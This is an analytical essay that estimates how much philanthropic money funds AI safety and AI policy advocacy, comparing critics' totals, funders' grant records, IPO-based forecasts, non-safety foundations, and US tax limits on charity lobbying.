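Weiss-Blatt published her largest total, $2.879 billion, on 17 October 2026 under the title *Nearly $3 Billion*. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $2.034 billion of it. She left roughly another $868 million out of the total.

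The total combines past grants with three other kinds of money. Transfers to affiliated bodies are payments from a funder to a linked organisation, which may then make its own grants. Recommendations are grants that a funder advises someone else to pay, as Longview does with its clients. Projected 2026 commitments are promises that funders were expected to make by the end of that year.

Of these, only past grants are certain to be money that donors have already awarded to someone outside their own circle. Transfers can be double counted, just as regrants can, and so can recommendations if the donor who pays also appears on the map. Projections may be wrong, and even if they are correct, the money had not yet influenced anybody when the map came out.

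Coefficient's share is hard to account for with past grants alone. Beyond the $330 million up to 2023 and the $400 million for 2025, about $1.3 billion would have to come from 2024 and 2026. Semafor reported in September 2026 that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion that year across all causes. About $1 billion of its promised support for GiveWell's recommendations appears to be for 2026. That would leave at most $1 billion for AI, animal welfare and Coefficient's other programmes combined.

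If Coefficient's AI grants in 2024 were no larger than in 2025, at least $900 million must come from 2026 or from items that the earlier figures did not cover. Since $900 million would be nearly everything Coefficient had left for the year, Weiss-Blatt almost certainly defined AI funding more broadly than those figures do. Transfers and recommendations could account for much of the difference.

These problems do little to weaken her main point that a few donors dominate. Coefficient's $2.034 billion is 71% of the total, against $845 million for everyone else. Removing half of Coefficient's money as double counting or wishful projection, and nothing from other donors, would still leave it with 55%. Its share would fall below half only if almost $1.2 billion of its money were removed. If the omitted $868 million were added and all of it came from other donors, Coefficient's share would be 54%.

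Giving has also grown quickly, though not as quickly as the totals suggest. The totals rose nearly sixfold in less than three years, from $500 million to $2.879 billion, but the first includes only grants and the last includes forecasts. Coefficient's own record is a fairer test, and it doesn't depend on how one treats transfers or Buterin's memecoins. Its AI programme took about seven years to grant its first $330 million and then gave more than that in 2025 alone.

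The total on a map of this kind does not measure spending on policy advocacy. It could double because Coefficient decided to buy more computing time for safety researchers, while spending on campaigns for legislation stayed the same. It could also stay level while money moved from laboratories to think tanks. Critics who want to show that donors are buying policy need a total that rises when money moves to think tanks but not when donors buy more computing time.

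### Larger totals from other critics

The Bull Moose Project's total of $5.9 billion is about twice Weiss-Blatt's latest, although both cover much the same network of donors. Most of the gap comes from their figures for Coefficient, which are $3.9 billion and $2.034 billion respectively. According to Semafor, Coefficient has given away $7 billion in its whole history, much of it for global health and animal welfare. The Bull Moose figure would be 56% of that and Weiss-Blatt's 29%, and hers includes some money that Coefficient had not yet given. Weiss-Blatt is a critic who has followed this funding for years and has no wish to play it down, so the Bull Moose Project's much higher total needs a very good explanation.

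It has still been widely repeated. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article by Lydia Moynihan, who cited the Bull Moose report as proof that "doomers have been spending a fortune". Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, told Moynihan that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting doomerism without regard for the consequences, chiefly that America would fall behind in the AI race. If the $5.9 billion includes money for malaria nets and vaccines, this account counts that money as part of a campaign against AI.

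Moynihan also cited the report's figure of more than $611 million for the network's political donations, and wrote that 99.8% of the candidates who received money were Democrats. Curi's count of spending on candidates by safety groups and individual donors in the 2026 elections was much lower, at $48 million. The two sums may cover different years and recipients. Several of these donors also have other political interests, and most of the $611 million probably went to campaigns in which AI was not an issue.

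## What do the funders' own figures and the field's estimates show?

The funding overview that Weiss-Blatt probably used dates from 2023, and its author updated it in January 2025. It is too old to describe current giving, but it is a baseline for judging how much giving has grown.

The author added up the AI safety grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy and several other funds by year. Open Philanthropy's came to about $336 million up to 2023, or 12% of its total giving. In 2023 alone it gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. Campos and Schiff's figure of $330 million also relies on Open Philanthropy's records, so it does not independently confirm the total. They mention that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, a grant that some people in the field believe sped up the technology they were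 worried about. If both totals include that grant, as they probably do, about 9% of the "AI safety" money went to an AI developer.

Several of the author's choices kept the total down. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so the author subtracted those payments to avoid counting them twice. The overview counts grants from FTX's Future Fund only up to August 2022, because many recipients of later grants had to return the money after FTX's bankruptcy. It omits Buterin's $665 million gift, smaller funds, most individual donors, university research and the AI companies' own safety teams. The author separately estimated that those teams cost $32 million a year at four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying the number of staff by roughly twice their salary.

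### More than half a billion dollars in 2025

A newer source is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the online funding platform Manifund keeps up to date. Its November 2026 version covers 13 funders (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
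| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

A version from the summer of 2026 totaled about $550 million for 2025. Coefficient accounts for 72% of that total, almost exactly its share of Weiss-Blatt's much larger map.

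Manifund warns that some money may appear in two rows, though not enough to change the overall picture. That seems right for 2025. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants for urgent projects, gave only $1.75 million through Manifund, and BlueDot had barely begun making grants. Coefficient could be a larger source of overlap, because donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of its grants across all causes in 2025. If any of those donors has its own row, its gifts could be counted twice. The 2026 column has more overlap, since Moskovitz is also funding part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round and part of the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new joint grantmaking scheme.

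Several entries are guesses. The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly figures, and Manifund can itemise only 9% of the money it attributes to the fund. Astralis, a British nonprofit that pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, has no figure for 2025, but it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of that probably belongs in the total.

The table also leaves out some advocacy because it covers only grants. It has no row for the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.1 million of grants in 2025, and even if Manifund added one, the row would not include the money the institute spends on its own campaigns.

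### Checking the figures against the funders' statements

Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of two public lists of 2025 grants. The list for its main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, totals $324.3 million, and the list for its GCR Opportunities Fund totals $85.0 million. "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks, so some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI. The second fund's total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in the two weeks before 1 October 2026, so staff were apparently still changing the dates or categories of the previous year's grants.

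Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a different figure, $351 million for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2025. This is $27 million more than the total on the main AI fund's public list, even though that fund also pays for governance and policy. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also suggests that the list is incomplete. It reports more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, while the list has 189 grants of every kind. Coefficient sometimes combines grants into one entry, which could explain the lower grant count but not the $27 million difference.

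Longview's figure is harder to establish. Manifund uses $60 million, from a post by a member of Longview's team. Longview Philanthropy said in a year-end statement that it directed over $50 million in 2025, including its work on nuclear weapons, and a later job advertisement put its giving for all causes at over $75 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is much easier to check, because its website gives $35 million for 2025 and its list of recommendations adds up to $34.3 million.

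The 2025 total would fall to about $480 million if none of the GCR Opportunities grants concerned AI, and could exceed $600 million if Coefficient left many policy grants unpublished. Both figures are consistent with Hazell's (2026) estimate in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the field's grantmakers direct "hundreds of millions of dollars a year".

The 2026 figures are much less certain. In March, Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. By May, Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants there and posts as lukeprog, expected about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone (lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). In September, Coefficient said it was on track for more than $1 billion. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

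Coefficient's public lists for 2026 show only $287 million. Manifund found three grants missing from the lists: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million to Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety. These grants bring the sum to about $527 million. Coefficient may not have published the rest, or may not have awarded it yet.

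Longview's expected total for the year has already changed a great deal. The summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that Longview's count of its AI giving since 2018 had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that rise gives about $350 million for the year. The November version instead uses $200 million, a target from hiring material that Longview has since taken down.

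### How much of the growth is real?

Coefficient's AI giving appears to have grown ninefold in two years, from the overview's $46 million in 2023 to Manifund's $409 million in 2025, but those figures come from different people using different categories. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 use the same category for both years, so they help to separate growth from changes in definition.

| Step | Increase | Likely cause |
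|---|---:|---|
| Overview's 2023 figure ($46 million) to Coefficient's 2024 figure ($168 million) | $122 million | Growth mixed with a change of category |
| Coefficient's 2024 figure to its 2025 figure ($351 million) | $183 million | Growth |
| Coefficient's 2025 figure to Manifund's ($409 million) | $58 million | Differences in category and coverage |

About half of the $363 million increase is real growth in commitments, and about a sixth comes from counting differently. The remaining third could be either. Some of it probably comes from fieldbuilding, which is much the same as capacity building. Coefficient's figure explicitly includes fieldbuilding, while the overview treated Open Philanthropy's grants for the effective altruism community as a separate cause.

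Coefficient spent $46 million on technical safety in 2024, the same amount that the overview gives for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the overview's total wasn't limited to technical research. It included $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends. Coefficient's technical grants rose to $157 million in 2025, more than three times the overview's total for 2023, so a broader definition can't explain most of the growth.

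Giving by other established funders grew much less evenly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, while Longview more than doubled its giving in 2025. According to the summer copy of the bulletin, the big funders apart from the OpenAI Foundation had all been in the field for a long time. Most of the extra money through 2025 therefore came from existing donors, above all Coefficient.

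The jump to $1 billion in 2026 overstates how fast recipients will spend. Coefficient reports commitments, and many of its large grants last several years. In September it announced a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI. The $22.7 million that Epoch lists for October 2026 is almost exactly a third of that, so it is probably the first year's payment. The $36 million grant to Redwood that Stan reported may be half of the two-year commitment of more than $70 million.

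### How much of it is policy work?

Neither Coefficient nor Longview publishes a yearly total for AI policy. Open Philanthropy put very different work under one label, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Its list of grants under that label includes both $1,557,000 for the running costs of Timaeus, a technical research group, and $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy. Even a separate total for "governance" would need further sorting, because *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* includes scholarships, career advice and advice for companies under that heading, as well as policy research and advocacy.

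Subtracting Coefficient's $157 million of technical grants from Manifund's $409 million total leaves $252 million, so policy can't be more than about 62% of the total if both figures are right. The true share must be a good deal lower, because the remainder also includes computer security and fieldbuilding, such as the $25.6 million for BlueDot's training work.

The policy grants that people have identified set a lower limit. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $11.5 million in April 2025, and the reader who corrected the search for the word "policy" named at least five grants of more than $1 million each. Even if the institute's grant was one of those five, the grants total more than $15 million, or about 4%. The true figure is surely higher, since nobody was trying to compile a full list.

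Coefficient's label for its $351 million does not mention policy. If the figure excludes policy, much of the $58 million gap between it and Manifund's figure may be policy grants. Counting the whole gap as policy would make policy about 14% of the total. This estimate is weak because the gap could include grants unrelated to AI, and Coefficient may not have published all its policy grants. Rounding to 15% and applying it to all 13 funders gives about $85 million for 2025, though the evidence is also consistent with half to twice that amount, or roughly $40 million to $170 million. The $85 million estimate is closest to a middle count.

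Information from the other funders does little to narrow the range. Longview lists US policy advocacy among its 2025 priorities but doesn't state an amount, and Schmidt Sciences' $10 million went to research projects.

Manifund's larger database, Trace, sorts grants by cause and might one day allow a better estimate. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026. By November it covered $3.5 billion, more than Weiss-Blatt's latest total. But Manifund (2026) cautions on the database's site that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have made mistakes. The database also includes Manifund's best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

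### Forecasts that depend on AI company shares

Forecasts of future giving are much larger because AI companies have made their founders and employees very rich. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that about $370 billion of AI wealth might eventually go to philanthropy, producing $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes. Getting from an estimate like this to AI policy takes a chain of multiplications:

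yearly policy money = gross assets × share that donors can sell × yearly payout × share for AI safety × share for policy

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, follows this chain as far as AI safety. In the base case, new money for the field rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays about level until 2035. Anthropic's founders provide $3.68 billion a year of this and the OpenAI Foundation $3.17 billion. Chuzeville calls it a scenario, not a forecast.

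The founders' part is easiest to update. Chuzeville's estimate starts with $78.3 billion of their wealth and implies that about 4.7% of it reaches AI safety each year. One way to get 4.7% is to assume that the founders can sell all their pledged shares, pay out 10% of the value each year and give 47% of that to AI safety. Many other combinations would give the same result. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is only 1.4%, so it provides less money even though its pool is almost three times as large.

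Chuzeville published the model in July 2026, four months before Anthropic's shares began trading. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the seven founders own about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged 80% of their holdings. At the offer price of $83, the pledged shares are worth $112 billion, the figure in Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. With the same percentages as before, and 15% for policy, the calculation becomes:

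$112 billion × 100% × 10% × 47% × 15% = about $790 million a year

That is more than the 13 funders in Manifund's table together gave for all AI safety purposes in 2025. The calculation's step before policy yields $5.3 billion a year for AI safety, compared with $3.68 billion in Chuzeville's version.

A lockup can prevent the founders from selling their shares for up to a year from 18 November 2026, although they may be able to sell some after about six months (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The company's filing also describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, so the amount that reaches charity could be zero.

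Chuzeville stresses the founders' ownership share, since each percentage point changes the result by about $326 million a year. The filing has largely settled that question. Anthropic gave 5% of its shares, or 846.8 million, to a new fund, which implies about 16.9 billion shares in total and a founders' stake of 10%. The model appears to have assumed about 11%. The other factors have much wider ranges:

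| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share price | $59 | $120 | 2.0 |
| Yearly payout | 10% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Share for AI safety | 12% | 50% | 4.2 |
| Share for policy | 4% | 62% | more than 15 |

The low price is from Anthropic's last private funding round. The high price is from 4 December 2026, when the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). The payout range comes from dividing Ransohoff's yearly figures by her $370 billion. The range for the AI safety share reflects how much giving has changed at one funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient. AI safety made up 12% of its giving up to 2023 and may make up about half in 2026.

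The share that goes to policy therefore affects the result most. The founders would provide about $38 million a year for AI policy with every factor at its low value, and $13.6 billion a year with every factor at its high value. Better forecasts of Anthropic's share price would do little to narrow that range.

The founders have said little about which causes they will choose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first explained the pledge in an essay in which he worried about the concentration of wealth. At least one founder plans to donate to a US government savings programme for children. It would be risky to assume that half of their giving will go to AI safety.

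Anthropic's listing also added money that Chuzeville's yearly figures leave out. Canelakes put the company's new Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts at a combined $144 billion or so on 23 November. The fund has no timetable for distributing its $74 billion and may give money directly to groups of people, including workers affected by AI. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and those who use donor-advised funds face no deadline for passing the money on. The $144 billion excludes Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards.

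Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic is harder to value. Pollard reports that they moved the shares into a nonprofit that they have not named, to avoid profiting personally. Coefficient similarly donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy funding doesn't depend on companies that the policies would affect.

Even if the money arrives, the field may not be able to use it quickly. Chuzeville estimated that the field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion in 2028, and that the backlog would reach about $20 billion by 2032. Manifund's table lists $1.85 billion for 2026, twice Chuzeville's estimate for 2028. The gap is partly due to different definitions, since Chuzeville's baseline for 2025 was $0.22 billion, well under half of Manifund's total for that year. But the 2026 figure also suggests that the field can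 absorb money faster than Chuzeville assumed, at least when measured by commitments.

Muehlhauser argued in May that the main limit was the number of people who could find and check projects. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation might still lack money because it wanted funders other than Coefficient, because the extra work fell below Coefficient's standard, or because staff had no time to assess it. He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. At those rates, giving away the founders' $5.3 billion a year would take 53 to 177 more grantmakers. Hazell estimated in March that the whole field had 30 to 60 grantmakers.

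## How much comes from foundations outside the AI safety movement?

Nearly all the money counted so far comes from donors worried about AI catastrophe. Other foundations fund AI policy work because they care about civil rights, jobs, elections or the power of large companies, and a tally of safety-aligned funders leaves them out by design. Their biggest joint commitment, Humanity AI, is $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Manifund counted from Coefficient in 2025.

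### From the 2023 pledge to Humanity AI

In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten of these foundations had jointly committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest, such as protecting democratic rights and helping workers cope with automation. It is unclear how much of that money they paid out or how much went to policy.

Six of the ten funders (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard) helped to launch Humanity AI in October 2025, along with the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Adding the two pledges to get $700 million would be a mistake, because a grant that Ford made in late 2025 could count towards both.

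The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the aim as loosening AI developers' grip on the technology. The formal commitment is broader. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, members agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A member could therefore meet this commitment by funding only artists and museums.

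The money also takes two routes. Since autumn 2025, members have been able to make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for the group. MacArthur's announcement doesn't break down the $500 million by route. Tracing the aligned grants means searching the records of ten foundations and deciding which grants are new and which they would have made anyway. The Distributed AI Research Institute, for instance, has received $1.25 million directly from Ford and another $500,000 from the pooled fund.

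The pooled grants are easier to follow. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) gives a headline figure that includes $10 million for a call for proposals that had not yet opened. The fund had awarded the other $8 million, and most of it can be sorted by the purposes in the announcement:

| Recipients | Amount | Work | Middle count? |
|---|---:|---|---|
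| AI Now Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Council on Foreign Relations, TechEquity | $2.0 million | Policy research, advocacy and pressure on companies | Yes |
| Pulitzer Center | $0.5 million | Helping journalists report on AI | Yes |
| Distributed AI Research Institute, Partnership on AI | $1.0 million | Community research; a forum for companies and civil society | Arguable |
| AI Civics | $3.0 million | Public education and community discussions in libraries | Arguable |
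| Kinfolk Tech, Student Defense | $1.0 million | Art and collective memory; guidance for colleges | No |
| Not itemised | $0.5 million | Unknown | Unknown |

This sorting puts between $2.5 million and $6.5 million of the $8 million (31% to 81%) in a middle count. A narrow count would be much smaller, because only the Center for Democracy and Technology's grant mentions advocacy and contact with regulators, although TechEquity's probably pays for some campaigning too.

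The $10 million call leans more towards activism. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million and excludes projects that consist mainly of research. Applicants can propose to shape the rules for AI, build AI that communities control, or resist uses of AI that they object to. One of its examples is workers organising for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace. But the lead organisation must be a 501(c)(3), so the grants can't pay for much lobbying as tax law defines it. Applications closed on 21 October 2026, so few recipients, if any, can have spent the money yet.

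A year after the launch, the pooled fund had announced awards worth 1.6% of the $500 million. The members may have given far more through their own programmes, so this doesn't show that they had broken their promise, but it is a reason not to count $100 million a year as money paid.

The Gates Foundation's $1 billion still adds almost nothing to a total for AI policy advocacy. Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, thinks governments must regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and children's development. But the foundation is organising a group of 60 partners to make AI work in more languages.

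### Is the OpenAI Foundation a philanthropy?

The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify than any of these. It is a charity that owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) used the foundation's tax filing to value its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand.

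The OpenAI Foundation's early grants had little to do with AI safety or policy. The filing shows about $41 million for 2025, close to the $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Recipients' work included job training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. Manifund therefore entered zero for the foundation's AI safety giving that year.

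The sums for 2026 are much larger. In March the foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly to begin meeting a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

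Most of the programmes the OpenAI Foundation has announced are outside AI policy. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists $50 million for community services, arts groups and local journalism. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, commit an initial $250 million to work on jobs and economic security. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, reports more than $130 million for AI resilience and mentions $100 million for medical research. These sums total at least $655 million, of which AI resilience is about a fifth.

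Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is separate from the $250 million for jobs. Manifund extrapolated its estimate from the $130 million and the plan to give away $1 billion. The estimate may well be too high for AI safety in the usual sense, because the resilience programme also covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. When Zaremba wrote, the foundation was still finalising the $130 million and had not named the recipients.

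It is unclear how much of this money will fund policy work. The model safety grants are meant to support basic research, independent testing and stronger industry standards. Standards often end up in law, so a generous middle count would include some of that money. The jobs programme could also fund research on taxes or benefits.

One argument for counting the OpenAI Foundation as philanthropy is that it is legally a charity with a duty to its mission, and on paper it controls the company. Other philanthropies also work with it as a peer. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, has announced a $50 million partnership with it to help cities improve public services. The OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, came from Coefficient. Wealth from a technology company is hardly a reason to exclude it, since the tallies include Good Ventures even though Moskovitz made his fortune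 at Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation also says that recipients of its community grants may use any company's AI tools, or none.

Those who would call it industry money reply that much the same people run the charity and the company. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed in September 2026. An agreement with California's attorney general had given the foundation a year to add a director who was not on the company's board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The site is hostile to OpenAI, but anyone can check its count against the two lists of directors. Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI.

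The financial conflict is also unusually large. If a new law lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation's holdings would fall by about $1.7 billion, which is more than it planned to give away in a year. Its directors would have less to spend on Alzheimer's research, though they would not lose that money personally. Giving the shares away, as Coefficient does by default, makes little sense for a foundation whose purpose includes controlling the company.

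Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, argues from donors' motives. A former head of the business side of the news organisation ProPublica, he treats OpenAI's grants to newsrooms, including those from the foundation's community fund, as corporate giving. He thinks the company almost certainly sees them as marketing that might also reduce support for regulation or taxes. This is his reading of OpenAI's interests, and he offers no evidence from inside the company. He is far less worried about individuals who got rich from AI, because there will be many of them and their motives will differ. By that test, Moskovitz is a philanthropist and the OpenAI Foundation is a corporate donor, even though both have had large stakes in AI companies.

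The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) found that charities and foundations had similar doubts about the OpenAI Foundation's independence. The best test would be whether it funds advocacy that could cost OpenAI money, such as a campaign for strict liability when AI causes harm. A few such grants would be stronger evidence of independence than the appointment of another independent director.

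Until then, it is safest to list the foundation on a separate line. Someone estimating how much charitable money supports AI safety work has good reason to include it, but someone comparing advocates of regulation with the AI industry should not count it on the advocates' side without knowing what the recipients do. The company's own grants are easier to classify. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* offers researchers $1 million and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, which is plainly industry money for policy research.

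Mixed funds are an older version of the same problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, set up in late 2023, whose donors fit no single label: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Packard, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund, by contrast, will be a wholly owned company, so it looks more like corporate giving than the OpenAI Foundation does. Olson reports that Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, but that promise would still allow grants for policy research.

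### What the other funders change

Adding these funders raises the estimate for policy proportionally more than the estimate for AI giving as a whole. The table below starts with the $1.85 billion forecast for 2026 in the November version of Manifund's digest, minus the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. Its assumptions are that Humanity AI's members give $100 million that year and that 31% to 81% of it goes to policy, as in the first pooled grants. For everyone else, the policy share is the rough 15% estimated earlier.

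| Funders included | All AI grants | Coefficient's share | Policy grants | Coefficient's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manifund's November list without the OpenAI Foundation | $1.60 billion | 62% | $240 million | 62% |
| Plus Humanity AI | $1.70 billion | 59% | $271–321 million | 47–55% |
| Plus the OpenAI Foundation | $1.95 billion | 51% | $309–359 million | 42–49% |

Adding Humanity AI increases the first total by only 6%, but it increases the policy total by 13% to 34%. The policy figures are uncertain because the pooled grants may be a poor guide to what the members fund on their own. Mellon, for example, has a long interest in the humanities and probably spends a smaller share of its money on policy than the pool does. Counting only the $8 million the pool has awarded hardly changes Coefficient's share.

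Even the last row is incomplete. Donors who favour light regulation also fund policy groups, often free-market think tanks that work on many subjects besides AI. Most tallies omit this funding because they were designed to measure the safety movement.

Funding from outside the AI safety movement doesn't contradict Weiss-Blatt's claim that a few donors dominate the field of existential risk, since she deliberately left out money for nearer-term concerns. The broader claim that one network pays for the push to regulate AI is weaker, because the Ford and MacArthur foundations were rich long before effective altruism existed and have their own reasons for wanting rules on automated lending or surveillance at work.

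The two groups of funders cooperate. According to *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (Omidyar Network, 2025), Omidyar Network co-chairs Humanity AI with MacArthur. It also sits with the Future of Life Institute on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition. One of the coalition's aims is to coordinate policy work, and its members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Coefficient has funded. A critic could reasonably call this an alliance, but its members draw on separate fortunes, and Ford could keep funding AI policy if Coefficient stopped.

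## Does a grant for research count as advocacy?

Once grants are sorted by donor, they still have to be sorted by activity, which is harder. Research and training account for most of the money in a broad count, so including them can make the total several times larger.

An activity looks most like advocacy when the people doing it work close to a government decision and ask for a particular result. Lobbyists do both, while researchers who run experiments on AI models usually do neither. The table lists activities from the clearest case of advocacy to the most doubtful.

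| Activity | A real grant | Narrowest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | $3 million from Coefficient to Americans for Responsible Innovation | Narrow |
| Campaigns | More than $1 million from Coefficient to Global Shield, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks | Narrow |
| Policy drafting | The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for the Center for AI Policy, which wrote model bills | Narrow if the group also promotes its drafts, otherwise middle |
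| Think-tank research | $11.5 million from Good Ventures to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Middle |
| Paid fellows in government offices | Nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy for the first Horizon fellows | Middle |
| Journalism | $807,000 from Jaan Tallinn to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Middle |
| Training | Nearly $40 million from Coefficient to MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research | Wide |
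| Technical research | $36 million from Coefficient to Redwood Research | Wide |

The middle rows are the hardest to put in order. A fellow in a senator's office works closer to lawmaking than a think-tank researcher does, but the senator decides what the fellow works on. Even work in the last row can be relevant to government. Redwood mostly runs experiments, but Stan reports that it also investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Regulators could well use findings of that kind.

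### How US tax law draws the line

Tax law defines lobbying but not advocacy more broadly. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a message to a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it.

The exception for nonpartisan analysis lets researchers express such a view. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, a report may conclude that legislation is appropriate if the report sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion. The exception doesn't protect a group that distributes the report to urge legislators to pass a law based on it. Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Analysis Fact Sheet* (2018) recommends the exception as a way for nonprofits to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses". Private foundations can use it too. So the people who advise nonprofits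 on these rules think work can be advocacy without meeting the legal definition of lobbying.

Charities can also do some lobbying in the strict sense. Those that choose the expenditure test get a limit that depends on their budget, as the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* explains. Suppose a charity spends $5.75 million a year on its charitable purposes, about what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's grant provides annually. With the rates for larger budgets from Political Law Briefing, the calculation is:

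| Part of the budget | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---:|---:|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $4.25 million | 5% | $212,500 |
| Total | 7.6% | $437,500 |

At most a quarter of the total, $109,375, can go to grass-roots lobbying. An appeal to voters about a ballot measure does not count toward this smaller limit, because the regulation treats voters in a referendum as legislators and the appeal as direct lobbying. If the charity exceeded its limit by $100,000, it would owe a 25% tax on the excess, or $25,000. It could also lose its tax exemption if it normally spent well over the limit. The overall limit is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million.

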